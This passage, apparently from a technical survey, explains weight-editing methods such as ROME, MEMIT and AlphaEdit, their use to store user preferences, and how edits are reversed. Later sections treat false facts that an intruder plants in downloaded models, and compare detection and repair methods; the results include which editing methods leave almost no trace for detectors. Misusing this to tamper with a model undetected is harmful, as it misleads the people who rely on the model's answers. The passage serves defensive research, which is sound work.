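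On this reading, a private adapter is probably personal data, because the operator trained it to reflect one user and stores it under that user's account. The Board does not regard a model as anonymous if it was fine-tuned on a person's voice recordings to mimic their voice, and an adapter that imitates someone's writing seems much the same. A private adapter is also the easiest kind of update to delete.

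Shared parts are harder to classify. A task adapter trained on data from 19,899 reviewers may reveal something about some of them and nothing about others. The Board says that if regulators find that a developer trained a model unlawfully, they can order the erasure of the data concerned or, where that is not possible and the measure is proportionate, of the whole dataset or the model itself. If the training was lawful but one contributor later withdraws consent, the official texts do not settle whether the operator must retrain the shared adapter, whether a filter or an approximate unlearning method would be enough, or what test would prove that the person's data are gone.

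## Writing one fact into the weights and editing it back

A direct edit changes the base weights, so there is no adapter to detach afterwards. An operator who kept neither the old weights nor a record of the change can try a reverse edit. ROME, the method of Meng and colleagues, is simple enough to work through by hand in both directions, which shows how a reverse edit can bring back the old answer and still leave the weights different from the original ones.

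### The key and the value

Meng and colleagues first looked for where a model retrieves a fact. They ran GPT-2 XL on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its activations. They then added noise to the subject's tokens, which made the correct answer, "Seattle", less likely. They repeated the noisy run, restoring one recorded activation at a time. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the correct answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of the effect at that token came from the MLPs.

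ROME therefore edits an MLP in the middle layers. An MLP has two weight matrices, and ROME treats the second as the memory. The key k is the vector that enters this matrix at the subject's last token. This vector varies with the preceding words, so ROME averages it over short random texts that end with the subject's name.

The program searches for the value v without changing any weights. It substitutes a trial vector for the matrix's output and adjusts it by gradient steps until the model gives the new answer a high probability. A second term in the loss penalises changes in how the model completes a prompt such as "Danielle Darrieux is a". This helps the edit change the model's answer about her language without changing its other predictions about her.

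Because the key comes from the subject's name, the edit may have no effect on a prompt that describes Darrieux without naming her. Edits also work in only one direction. Meng and colleagues point out that a model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits.

### The smallest change that stores the pair

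Many different matrices map k to v. ROME picks the one that disturbs other keys least. Let D be the change to W, and let r = v − Wk be the gap between the wanted value and the current one. The edit works if Dk = r. For any other key kⱼ, the output moves by Dkⱼ, so ROME minimises

Σⱼ ‖Dkⱼ‖² subject to Dk = r,

where the sum runs over a large sample of keys from Wikipedia text.

The rows of D can be found one at a time. Write C for Σⱼ kⱼkⱼᵀ, the table of how the sampled keys vary together. A row d, written as a column, adds dᵀCd to the total, and it has to satisfy dᵀk = rᵢ, where rᵢ is the matching entry of r. At the minimum, the gradient 2Cd must be a multiple of k, since otherwise a small adjustment could lower the total and still meet the condition. So d = cC⁻¹k for some number c, and the condition gives c = rᵢ / (kᵀC⁻¹k). Stacking the rows gives

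D = r(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k),

which is ROME's update.

### A worked edit

Let W be the 2 by 2 identity matrix, with k = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1). Suppose that the first number in the output stands for "French", the second for "English", and the model gives whichever answer has the larger number. To ignore the covariance, set C to the identity as well. The edit then goes as follows:

- current value: Wk = (1, 0), so the model answers "French"
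- gap: r = (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1)
- change: D = rkᵀ, with rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0)
- edited matrix: W' = W + D, with rows (0, 0) and (1, 1)

Now W'k = (0, 1), and the model answers "English". The key (0, 1) is perpendicular to k, so its output stays at (0, 1). But a key such as (0.8, 0.6) overlaps with k, so its output moves by 0.8 times the gap, from (0.8, 0.6) to (0, 1.4). If this key belongs to another French speaker, the edit has changed the model's answer for that person too.

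The covariance reduces such damage for common keys. Suppose the two numbers in a key tend to be large together, so that C has ones on the diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere. The formula then gives D = r(1, −0.5). The output for the key (0.8, 0.6) moves by 0.5 times the gap instead of 0.8 times. But the output for the less typical key (0, 1), which the simpler edit did not change, now moves by half the gap in the opposite direction.

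On real facts, ROME disturbs neighbours much less than in two dimensions. When Meng and colleagues tested it on GPT-2 XL, the edited model preferred the new answer on all the target prompts and 96.4 per cent of paraphrases. Its score on neighbouring facts fell only from 78.1 to 75.4 per cent.

### Many facts at once

ROME handles one fact at a time. MEMIT (Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer), a later method from the same group, computes many edits together and spreads them over several successive layers. It also drops the requirement that every key reach its new value exactly. With the keys as the columns of K and the gaps as the columns of R, the update to one matrix is

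D = RKᵀ(KKᵀ + λC)⁻¹,

where a larger λ gives more protection to existing keys. In the worked example, λ = 0.25 gives D = 0.8rkᵀ. The key then maps to (0.2, 0.8), which falls short of the target but still makes "English" win.

AlphaEdit, a 2025 method by Junfeng Fang and colleagues, builds on MEMIT. It takes a sample of keys to preserve and allows only changes that have no effect on them, so D must lie in their null space. If the worked edit has to preserve (0.8, 0.6), each row of D must be a multiple of (0.6, −0.8), and the smallest change that still maps k to v is D = r(1, −1.33). This leaves (0.8, 0.6) unchanged but moves (0, 1) by 1.33 times the gap. Two dimensions leave little room for such an edit, but a real model has thousands. The sampled keys hardly vary in many of them, so AlphaEdit can usually place its changes there.

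### Editing in a user's preferences

*Towards Effective Model Editing for LLM Personalization* (Huang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) uses the same methods to store personal preferences. It treats a preference as a fact with a subject, such as "my hobby", and a new answer, such as "cycling". Its test set, UPQA, is built from more than 1,000 invented preferences. Some questions are direct, such as "What's my hobby?" Others are rephrased, ask for a product, or require the model to apply the preference when the question doesn't mention hobbies, such as "What should I do this weekend?"

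ROME did well on the direct questions but failed to apply the preference to the other kinds. This fits how ROME works, since a question about the weekend may not produce the key for "hobby". Masked fine-tuning, which trains the model only on the tokens of the wanted answer, generalised better. Huang, Cui and colleagues also made edits with groups of synonyms, such as "pastime" and "recreation" for the subject and "biking" for the answer. This improved results on rephrased and indirect questions, and about three synonyms were enough for most of the gain.

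They then tested whether preferences last through a conversation. In one example, the user has a severe peanut allergy and later asks for restaurants in Thailand. For editing, the researchers reduced this preference to the subject "restaurants" and the answer "peanut-free". They placed up to ten turns of unrelated conversation before the question, and another language model judged whether the answer showed awareness of the allergy. When the preference appeared only in the prompt, before the unrelated turns, the share of such answers fell below 20 per cent by the eighth turn. The share stayed high for the edited models through all ten turns.

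The comparison is biased towards editing, because a service that stores preferences as text can insert them again beside each new question. Huang, Cui and colleagues expected retrieval to have the same problem in long conversations, but did not test it. The judge was also lenient, because it counted any sign that the model was aware of the preference. A model that mentioned peanuts in every answer about restaurants would score well, even when the user was booking for someone else.

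The edits did little measurable damage. On Llama-3-8B, ROME changed scores on four tests of knowledge and reasoning by at most half a percentage point. On OLMo-2-7B, accuracy on school maths problems fell from 58.4 to 57.3 per cent, a drop about as large as the variation between edits. These are averages over only five edits, so they are weak evidence about the effect of storing hundreds of preferences for one user.

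Huang, Chen and Yen (2026), in *PersonaEdit*, tested larger numbers of edits on 30 people from OpinionQA, a collection of survey answers on social and political questions. For each person, they wrote up to 200 answers into Llama-3.1-8B and tested whether the model could predict the person's other answers, usually more than 700. Editing raised accuracy from 33.4 to 44.7 per cent. The unedited model reached 44.6 per cent when the prompt included a short description of the person and three relevant past answers. Combining the edits with this prompt gave 47.0 per cent, 2.4 points more than the prompt alone.

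Results at this scale depended heavily on the method. The next table shows Huang, Chen and Yen's results for Llama-3.1-8B, in per cent. The last column averages several tests of language and reasoning.

| Method | Edited answers | Paraphrased questions | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 39.7 | 41.0 | 62.9 |
| ROME | 39.3 | 40.8 | 62.5 |
| MEMIT | 89.7 | 64.7 | 63.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 89.5 | 66.3 | 62.9 |

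ROME almost always succeeds with single facts, but it had almost no effect on the answers here. General ability also hardly changed, so the model seems to have retained little of the edits, rather than retaining them and losing other skills. MEMIT and AlphaEdit stored most of the answers without lowering general ability here, but on GPT-J they lowered it by 1.9 and 1.4 points, respectively.

General tests can miss unwanted changes in how a model predicts a person's other opinions. In a separate experiment, Huang, Chen and Yen edited a model with 120 answers on one topic for each of ten people. Accuracy on the edited questions rose by about 50 points. On other questions about the same topic, it rose by an average of 1.6 points, with individual changes ranging from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 22.6. Four people's results got worse and three improved. On unrelated topics, results improved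 for nine of the ten people, and the average gain across all ten was 3.5 points. Some of the gain may therefore come from the model learning how to answer a survey. Testing each person's edits on someone else's answers would help separate this effect from learning the person's opinions.

The researchers did not test multi-turn conversations, and they call rolling back edits an unsolved problem for real services. *CounterMoral* (2026) extends editing from opinions to moral judgements. It reports tests of ROME and other editors on GPT-2 XL, where the key for ROME comes from the last token of the phrase that describes an action.

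Each user needs a separate edited model or a separately stored change, because different users' facts can share the same subject, such as "my hobby". A single ROME edit to GPT-J can be stored as a column of 4,096 numbers and a row of 16,384, whose product is the change to the weights. Together they take up about 41 kB in 16-bit precision. But a batch of 200 edits can produce a change of rank 200 in every edited matrix. If the method edits five layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the stored changes take up about 37 MB, more than four times the size of a rank-8 OPPU adapter on Llama-2-7B.

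### Turning a steering vector into an edit

Editing can also change a general trait. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, start from steering vectors and convert them into rank-one changes to many small parts of the model. Each part is either the output matrix of one attention head, a unit within the attention step, or the output weights of one MLP neuron. For a part with weights Wᵢ, the change is

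ΔWᵢ = λᵢŝqᵢᵀ.

Here ŝ is the steering vector for that layer and block, scaled to length one. The output moves only along this direction. The vector qᵢ is Wᵢᵀŝ, also scaled to length one, so the change is largest for inputs where the part's output is already large along ŝ.

The strength λᵢ depends on gᵢ, the cosine of the angle between the steering vector and the part's output for an average input:

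λᵢ = sign(gᵢ) max(|gᵢ| − ρα, 0) / (ρ(1 − α)).

The method reinforces parts that contribute to the trait and weakens those that oppose it. The settings ρ and α control the size of the edits and how many parts they affect. With ρ = 0.5 and α = 0.4, parts with |gᵢ| below 0.2 stay unchanged. A part with gᵢ = 0.5 gets an edit strength of 1, and one with gᵢ = −0.35 gets −0.5.

Sun and colleagues compared Steer2Edit with adding steering vectors while the model runs. At equal performance on unrelated tasks, Steer2Edit did better than the best steering method by 17.2 per cent on safety, 9.8 per cent on truthfulness and 12.2 per cent on shortening the model's reasoning. The safety test measured how often the model refused harmful requests under attacks designed to bypass its refusals. Edits for safety and truthfulness were concentrated in a few attention heads, while shortening reasoning required changes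 to neurons in many layers.

These are traits for a whole model, and the method has yet to be tested on one user's preferences. Removing a trait would be harder than with ordinary steering, where the operator can just set the strength to zero. Subtracting a saved copy of each ΔWᵢ would restore the weights, apart from rounding error. Running the method again with the opposite steering vector generally would not restore them, because it would calculate new strengths from the edited weights.

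### Undoing the worked edit

In the worked example, W' has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the operator wants to restore "French". Suppose they know the key and the old value (1, 0). The gap is now (1, 0) − (0, 1) = (1, −1), so the reverse change has rows (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Adding it to W' gives the identity matrix, which restores the old output for every key.

A real reverse edit starts with the word "French" and must search for a value that produces it. Suppose it finds (0.9, 0.1). The gap is (0.9, −0.9), and the new matrix W'' has rows (0.9, 0) and (0.1, 1). The model answers "French" again, but W'' differs from W by a matrix with rows (−0.1, 0) and (0.1, 0). This residue can affect other answers. For the key (0.55, 0.5), the original matrix gave the output (0.55, 0.5), so the model answered "French" by a narrow margin. With W'', the output is (0.495, 0.555), and the model answers "English".

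The search can also go too far in the other direction, which is probably more common because it pushes the probability of "French" very high, whatever the original model gave it. If it finds (1.5, −0.5), W'' has rows (1.5, 0) and (−0.5, 1). Under the original matrix, the key (0.5, 0.55) belonged to an English speaker, but its output is now (0.75, 0.3), so the model answers "French". In both cases, the edit looks completely successful on the target prompt.

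With ROME, the key should be almost the same in the reverse edit as in the first edit, because the model computes the key before it reaches the edited matrix. MEMIT changes several layers in succession, and a change to an early layer alters the keys that reach the later ones. A reverse edit with MEMIT may therefore differ from the first edit in both keys and values.

### Edits and reverse edits on 1,000 facts

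Caddeo and colleagues tested this on 1,000 records from CounterFact. They wrote false answers into GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, then tried to reverse each edit by running the same method with the true and false answers swapped. They reloaded the original model before each new test, but never used saved weights for the reversal. Besides ROME and MEMIT, they tested localized fine-tuning, which trains one layer's MLP on the wanted answer. They ran it only on GPT-J, where 859 cases finished and the rest ran out of GPU memory.

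The next table shows the state of the models after the first edit, in per cent, and the largest rise in perplexity at each stage. The rise is given as a ratio to the original model's perplexity, so 1 means no change.

| Method and model | New answer preferred | On paraphrases | Neighbours still correct | Largest perplexity ratio after edit | After reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 100 | 97.7 | 75.6 | 80,459 | 3,834 |
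| ROME, GPT-J | 100 | 99.8 | 79.0 | 1,204 | 1,229,461 |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 94.5 | 80.9 | 77.0 | 1.0008 | 1.0014 |
| MEMIT, GPT-J | 100 | 95.5 | 81.3 | 1.0022 | 1.0049 |
| Fine-tuning, GPT-J | 100 | 97.0 | 10.2 | 1.68 | 2.53 |

After the reversal, ROME's edited models preferred the old answer again in 99.9 per cent of cases. Neighbouring facts recovered too, from 75.6 to 78.4 per cent on GPT-2 XL and from 79.0 to 83.9 per cent on GPT-J. MEMIT was less effective than ROME at inserting false answers into GPT-2 XL, but it restored the preference for the old answers in 98.9 per cent of cases.

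Caddeo and colleagues also evaluated the unedited models, but their results tables omit those models' scores on the facts, so it is hard to tell whether a high score after the reversal means the model has recovered. Meng and colleagues' scores can serve as a substitute because they ran the same measures on the same two models, with larger samples from CounterFact. The next table compares Meng and colleagues' scores for the unedited models with Caddeo and colleagues' scores after a reverse edit. All figures are the percentage of cases in which the model prefers the original answer.

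| Model and prompts | Unedited | After ROME | After MEMIT | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, target | 77.8 | 99.9 | 98.9 | not tested |
| GPT-2 XL, paraphrases | 75.3 | 96.1 | 96.2 | not tested |
| GPT-2 XL, neighbours | 78.1 | 78.4 | 78.4 | not tested |
| GPT-J, target | 83.7 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 100 |
| GPT-J, paraphrases | 81.4 | 97.9 | 98.3 | 99.5 |
| GPT-J, neighbours | 83.0 | 83.9 | 83.5 | 99.3 |

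The unedited GPT-2 XL preferred the false answer in about 22 per cent of cases, and after the reverse edit it almost never did. The reversal therefore taught the model a true fact that it had not preferred before in roughly a fifth of cases. The samples differ, but sampling error is far too small to explain the gap. The same happened on paraphrases and on GPT-J. By Caddeo and colleagues' definition of reversibility, these models have not recovered on the target or its paraphrases.

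ROME and MEMIT brought both models' scores on neighbouring facts to within a point of their unedited scores. This is good evidence of recovery, but the averages could hide changes that cancel out, since a model may have started answering some prompts correctly and others incorrectly. Comparing each prompt's result before the edit and after the reversal would show how often this happened.

Fine-tuning also changed the model's answers about other subjects. In CounterFact, the neighbouring subjects used to check an edit share its original answer, so for Darrieux they are other French speakers. After the first edit, only 10.2 per cent of neighbours kept the right answer, which suggests that the model had come to favour "English" over "French" for nearly everyone. After the reversal, 99.3 per cent were right, against 83.0 per cent in the unedited model, so the model had probably learned to favour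 the old answer just as indiscriminately, although Caddeo and colleagues interpret the result as effective realignment with the original fact.

The researchers fine-tuned without limiting the size of the weight changes, so this result applies only to that version of fine-tuning. Their results after the first edit closely match those Meng and colleagues got from unconstrained fine-tuning of GPT-J. When Meng and colleagues limited the changes, 78.6 per cent of neighbours stayed correct, but the new answer carried over to only 47.9 per cent of paraphrases. Nobody has tried reversing the constrained version in this set-up.

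Reversal also tended to move the models further from the original on ordinary text. With ROME on GPT-J, the median rise in perplexity grew from 0.01 per cent after the edit to 0.04 per cent after the reversal. With MEMIT on GPT-2 XL, it grew from 0.008 to 0.015 per cent. These amounts are tiny, but they are consistent with the second edit adding its own disturbance without fully cancelling the first. Only fine-tuning typically changed perplexity by a sizeable amount.

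### Rare collapses

A ROME edit occasionally ruins the whole model. Caddeo and colleagues found that the same four edits caused a collapse, as measured by perplexity, in both GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. One changed Chicago's twin city from Warsaw to Istanbul, and another moved a place named Arthur from Illinois to California. The other two concerned a twin city of Moscow and the country where a place named Bay is located.

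The reverse edit did not repair these models. Averaged over the two models, perplexity fell after the reversal in the two twin-city cases and rose in the other two, but it ended at 75,000 or more in all four. On GPT-J, the largest ratio of perplexity to the original rose from about 1,200 after the edit to 1.2 million after the reversal. The median barely changed, so an operator who checked only the median would miss the problem.

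Caddeo and colleagues suggest that geographic facts are risky to edit because places are linked to many others, so one change can spread. Each of the four prompts also begins with a one-word subject, which may be a simpler explanation. ROME averages its key over texts in which other words come first, and a model's activations at the first token are often unusual. If a program combines an averaged key with one from the bare prompt, the denominator in ROME's formula can come close to zero, making the weight change enormous. Testing the same facts with a few words before the subject would help decide between these explanations.

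MEMIT caused no collapses in these tests, which is a reason to prefer it even for single facts. With any method, measuring perplexity after each edit would catch failures this severe. The remedy is to reload the saved weights, since another edit may make the damage worse.

### From public facts to personal ones

Caddeo and colleagues tested the easiest form of reversal. They made one edit, reversed it, and measured which of two answers the model preferred. A personalized model might go through hundreds of edits before the user wants one removed. Their two models date from 2019 and 2021 and lack the instruction training of modern assistants. They also did not compare the reverted weights with the originals, so the size of any remaining difference is unknown. They state that reversal does not completely undo the edit, though they consider the result functionally equivalent to the original model.

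Preferences pose a further problem because the reverse edit has no single old answer to aim at, as it does in every CounterFact record. Before an edit, a model asked "What's my hobby?" may guess, ask the user, or say that it doesn't know, depending on the conversation. A reverse edit towards "I don't know" would teach it one fixed reply, which could interfere if the user later mentions a hobby in the prompt. Even such a reverse edit is difficult when nobody knows what the original edit replaced, and Youssef and colleagues have to work from the edited weights alone.

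An operator can avoid the search by saving D when making the edit. Subtracting D later removes the edit, apart from rounding error, if the saved record covers every matrix the method changed. Fine-tuning in the meantime can still change how the model answers, and it may weaken the edit before anyone tries to remove it.

ROME computes each edit from the current weights, so subtracting an early edit can spoil later ones, as with adapters trained on top of one another. To remove an old edit cleanly, the operator should return to the saved base model and recompute the remaining edits.

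## Undoing an edit without the original weights

Someone who downloads a model from a public site may discover that another person has planted a false fact in it. For most open models, the simplest remedy is to download the developer's original. That doesn't help if the original is no longer available, or if the altered model also contains useful fine-tuning, since a comparison with the original would show all the changes together. Without the original, the repairer has only the altered weights, and may not know which fact changed, which matrix holds the change, or what the model used to answer.

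Youssef and colleagues devised a repair for this situation that needs no training and no information about the edit. ROME stores a fact by adding a rank-one matrix to the weights, and the repair relies on this matrix often being large compared with the original weights.

### Dropping the largest components

The repair uses the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices:

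W' = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each vᵢ is an input direction of length one, and uᵢ is the output direction to which the matrix sends it. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions. The singular value σᵢ is the factor by which the matrix stretches an input along vᵢ, and the terms run from the largest value to the smallest. Youssef and colleagues delete the first k terms and keep the rest:

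W̃ = Σ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, summed over i > k.

Suppose a 4 by 4 matrix has 3, 2, 1 and 0 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. An edit adds 10 to the last diagonal entry, so the singular values become 10, 3, 2 and 1. The largest singular component is exactly the edit, and deleting it restores the original matrix. If the edit had added only 2.5, the largest component would be the original 3. Deleting that component would damage the original matrix and leave the edit in place, and deleting the two largest would remove both the edit and the 3.

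Real edits overlap with directions that the matrix already uses, so the decomposition mixes the edit with the original weights. Even a successful repair therefore loses some of the original weights. The loss is small if k is small compared with the number of components in the matrix. The matrix that ROME edits has 1,600 components in GPT-2 XL and 4,096 in Llama-3-8B.

Youssef and colleagues tested how well the edit separates from the rest by comparing the rows of each component with those of the true edit. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. In GPT-2 XL, the top component scored 0.98, so it was almost identical to the edit. In GPT-J, the first two components scored 0.77 and 0.45. In Llama-3-8B, the first four scored between 0.20 and 0.37, so no single component contained the edit.

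The size of the edit may explain the difference. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the edited layer pushes a model towards the new answer. This push was 35 times the normal level in GPT-2 XL, but increased only modestly in the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. As in the example with 2.5, a smaller edit mixes with the matrix's own large components.

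### How many answers come back

Youssef and colleagues tested the repair on 310 ROME edits from CounterFact, covering 31 types of fact, with one edit in the model at a time. The next table gives the percentage of original answers that returned, the percentage of planted answers that remained, and the average KL divergence from the original model.

| Model | Originals back, k = 1 | Originals back, best k | Best k | Planted answers left at best k | KL before repair | KL at k = 15 |
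|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 87.1 | 94.5 | 11 | 1.3 | 6.04 | 0.01 |
| GPT-J | 32.3 | 80.0 | 14 | 2.3 | 11.57 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.5 | 80.0 | 15 | 6.5 | 10.07 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.9 | 62.9 | 13 | 26.1 | 8.99 | 1.53 |

The results of dropping one component (k = 1) largely follow the similarity scores. Doing so repairs most edits in GPT-2 XL but almost none in Llama-3-8B, where a dozen or more components must be dropped. On Qwen2.5-7B, about a quarter of the planted answers remain even at the best setting. On a second, smaller set of facts from the Yago knowledge base, the best repair rates were 97 per cent for GPT-2 XL, 84 per cent for GPT-J and 73 per cent for Llama-3-8B.

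The KL divergence varies widely between prompts. For Llama-3-8B at k = 15, the standard deviation is 1.78, about three times the mean, so the repaired model's outputs are probably close to the clean model's on most prompts and far from them on a few. The calculation covers only prompts about the edited facts. On six general language tests, repaired versions of Llama-3-8B did about as well as the edited versions, which suggests that the repair does little further harm. Only a comparison with the clean model would show whether the repair also undoes any general damage from the edit.

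The share of returned answers is a rough measure because it compares only the next token. For the prompt "Concha Espina passed away at", Llama-3-8B originally continued with "the age of 70" and, after a repair, with "the age of 88". This counts as a success because both begin with "the". On a prompt about David Beckham's profession, GPT-2 XL's answer changed from "soccer player" to "footballer", which counts as a failure.

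A successful repair also restores the model's original mistakes. Llama-3-8B originally placed the French aviator Charles Nungesser in the United States. An edit changed the location to Mumbai, and the repair changed it back to the United States.

### Other editing methods and larger numbers of edits

The same repair works less well on methods that spread an edit over several matrices. Youssef and colleagues tested it on MEMIT and AlphaEdit by dropping k components from every edited matrix. They also tested it on 1,000 edits made at once and 1,000 made in ten successive batches of 100. The next table shows the highest percentage of original answers recovered, with k in brackets.

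| Method and model | One edit | 1,000 at once | Ten batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | not tested | not tested | 81 (750) |
| MEMIT, GPT-J | not tested | 59 (105) | 59 (125) |
| MEMIT, Mistral-7B | 75 (54) | 67 (490) | not tested |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5-7B | 55 (33) | 47 (1,065) | 49 (565) |
| AlphaEdit, GPT-2 XL | 81 (475) | 81 (550) | 81 (465) |
| AlphaEdit, Llama-3-8B | 64 (2,162) | 63 (1,065) | 62 (1,165) |

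Going from one edit to a thousand lowers recovery by about 8 points for MEMIT and hardly at all for AlphaEdit. But the repair has to remove far more of the model. For a single AlphaEdit change to Llama-3-8B, the best setting deletes over half of the 4,096 components in each edited matrix. Youssef and colleagues attribute this to AlphaEdit's null-space constraint, which makes the edit less prominent. They checked general ability only after ROME edits with k = 15, so it is unclear how well a model works on other tasks after losing over half the components in several matrices.

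Choosing k is also hard in practice, because the researchers picked the best value using the original answers, which a repairer doesn't know. With ROME, results change slowly once k is above about ten, so the exact value matters little. Results are much more sensitive to k with MEND, which uses a hypernetwork to compute edits. On GPT-J, dropping one component of a MEND edit restored 71 per cent of answers, dropping two restored 11 per cent, and dropping three restored 47 per cent. A repairer who doesn't know the editing method could therefore easily choose a value that makes the model worse.

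### Keeping the wanted edits

Dropping the top components removes good edits along with bad ones. If an operator has corrected 50 outdated facts and an intruder has planted 50 false ones, the operator wants to reverse only the false ones. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) attempts this without the original model, assuming that the operator already knows which facts to reverse.

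Their method keeps the top components but multiplies each entry of the vectors uᵢ and vᵢ by a trainable number between 0 and 1, called a gate. The training target for each unwanted fact is the output of a model with the top components deleted, used in place of the missing original. A second term in the loss limits changes at all tokens except the last token of the subject, which is where ROME and related methods make their edits.

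As a simple alternative, Jiang and colleagues used AlphaEdit to write new edits towards the same target. They made 100 edits to Llama-3-8B and tried to reverse 50 of them. The next table shows their results on CounterFact, in per cent. "Reversed" means the model's answer for an unwanted edit matches the original model's, and "kept" means its answer for a wanted edit is unchanged.

| Repair | ROME: reversed | ROME: kept | MEMIT: reversed | MEMIT: kept | AlphaEdit: reversed | AlphaEdit: kept |
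|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 100 | 21 | 100 | 26 | 100 |
| Drop top components | 79 | 31 | 61 | 24 | 51 | 35 |
| New edits | 76 | 91 | 59 | 77 | 51 | 79 |
| Gates | 76 | 84 | 59 | 55 | 50 | 57 |

Even without a repair, 21 to 28 per cent of the answers match the original, partly because the test uses different wording from the edits. For AlphaEdit, the repair therefore raises the share from 26 to about 50 per cent. Gates preserve many more wanted edits than dropping whole components does, but on these facts writing new edits preserves even more and reverses as many unwanted ones. On a second collection of questions, ZsRE, gates usually did better. An operator who knows which facts are wrong could reasonably try new edits before anything more elaborate.

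### Reading the planted answer from the weights

Someone repairing a model without knowing what changed must first find out whether it contains an edit. Youssef and colleagues deleted between 0 and 15 of the top components from a matrix and counted how many different continuations the model gave to ordinary Wikipedia passages. For GPT-J, the average was 1.37 with the original matrix and 2.46 with an edited one. For Llama-3-8B, the figures were 1.36 and 1.84. Edited matrices are more sensitive to losing their top components, but the smaller gap in Llama-3-8B would make it harder to tell whether a single matrix had been edited.

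The researchers then tried to recover the planted answer itself with a program called EditScope. It treats the edited matrix as the input and the planted answer as the output:

1. The training set contains 600 matrices, each with one known edit.
2. For each example, the program inserts the edited matrix into the model and runs the model on the same five meaningless tokens.
3. Training adjusts the other weights in one layer until the model responds with the answer that the edit planted.

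Since the five tokens never change, the model can get the answer only from the matrix. The next table shows the percentage of matrices for which EditScope named the planted answer, measured on matrices it was not trained on. The last column covers types of fact that were absent from the training set.

| Editing method and model | Familiar types of fact | New types of fact |
|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 99.4 | 99.7 |
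| ROME, GPT-J | 97.6 | 94.4 |
| ROME, Llama-3-8B | 96.5 | 91.2 |
| ROME, Qwen2.5-7B | 91.2 | 87.5 |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5-7B | 91.2 | 83.4 |
| MEMIT, Mistral-7B | 66.2 | 61.2 |
| AlphaEdit, GPT-2 XL | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| AlphaEdit, Llama-3-8B | 2.8 | 0.1 |

ROME pushes the probability of the new answer so high that it leaves a clear trace in the weights, while AlphaEdit leaves almost no trace for EditScope to use. EditScope therefore works only if the intruder's method left a clear enough trace. It also has to be trained on edits to the same model. In the experiments, these edits were apparently made to the clean model, which the repairer doesn't have. The repairer would have to make them to the suspect model instead, which might work less well.

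The planted answer is only part of a fact. If EditScope returns "English", the repairer still doesn't know whose mother tongue the edit changed. A separate classifier predicted the type of fact, such as mother tongue or place of birth. Its accuracy across 30 types was 65 per cent for GPT-2 XL, 57 per cent for GPT-J and 27 per cent for Llama-3-8B, compared with about 4 per cent for the baseline. The answer and the predicted type would together narrow the search, but the repairer would still have to test many possible subjects.

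### One mask for many edits

Holmov and colleagues tested whether edits to different facts depend on the same weights. They trained a mask, a table of zeros and ones with the same shape as the edited matrix W'. The repaired matrix is

W' ⊙ K,

where K is the mask and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. A one keeps a weight and a zero deletes it. For ROME, they trained a single mask on 3,000 edits, each with its own edited matrix, and tested it on 1,700 edits to other facts. The training rewards a mask for making the old answer more likely than the new one, for deleting few weights, and for keeping the model's outputs close to the original's.

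For MEMIT, they made 1,000 edits at once and masked only the last edited layer. The next table shows results for unseen edits. All columns except the perplexities are percentages.

| Method and model | Weights deleted in the layer | Old answer preferred | Top answer as in original | Perplexity: original | Edited | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0 | 82 | 77 | 17.80 | 44.51 | 25.68 |
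| ROME, Llama-3.2-3B | 10.0 | 79 | 72 | 9.46 | 9.59 | 10.14 |
| ROME, Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 68 | 66 | 7.43 | 8.07 | 7.76 |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5 | 74 | 78 | 17.80 | 17.90 | 19.00 |
| MEMIT, Llama-3.2-3B | 8.8 | 78 | 65 | 9.46 | 10.78 | 12.53 |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 | 70 | 60 | 7.43 | 7.66 | 7.74 |

The ROME masks also worked on ten types of fact outside the training set, where the old answer won in 77 per cent of cases on GPT-2 XL and 59 per cent on Llama-3.2-3B. In one case, a ROME edit had ruined GPT-2 XL, and the mask brought perplexity down from 21.8 million to 55. But where the edit had done little general harm, the mask usually added some. After MEMIT edits and masking, Llama-3.2-3B's perplexity was 32 per cent higher than the original model's.

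The mask does more than delete the weights that the edit changed most. In GPT-2 XL, the deleted weights had changed, on average, only a tenth as much as weights across the whole matrix. Holmov and colleagues also tried simpler rules. Deleting the 30 per cent of weights that the edit had changed most reversed over 90 per cent of edits, but finding those weights requires the original matrix. Deleting whole columns reversed 90 per cent of edits only when nearly the entire matrix was deleted.

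That last result shows that a repair can bring back most old answers by disabling the edited layer almost completely, because the other layers can still produce those answers. A high reversal score therefore doesn't prove that a method has located the edit. The mask's score is stronger evidence of this because the mask deletes so little.

However, training the mask for repair requires the original model's outputs, and anyone who can run the original model can usually just restore its weights. Using the mask on a model that may be unedited is also risky. Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, applied such masks to unedited models and asked them factual questions. GPT-2 XL answered 21.7 per cent correctly without a mask, but only 4.4 to 14.3 per cent with one, depending on which editing method the mask was for. GPT-J's accuracy fell by 4 to 7 percentage points,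 while Llama-3-8B's changed by between −4 and +1 points.

### Whether the old fact is still there

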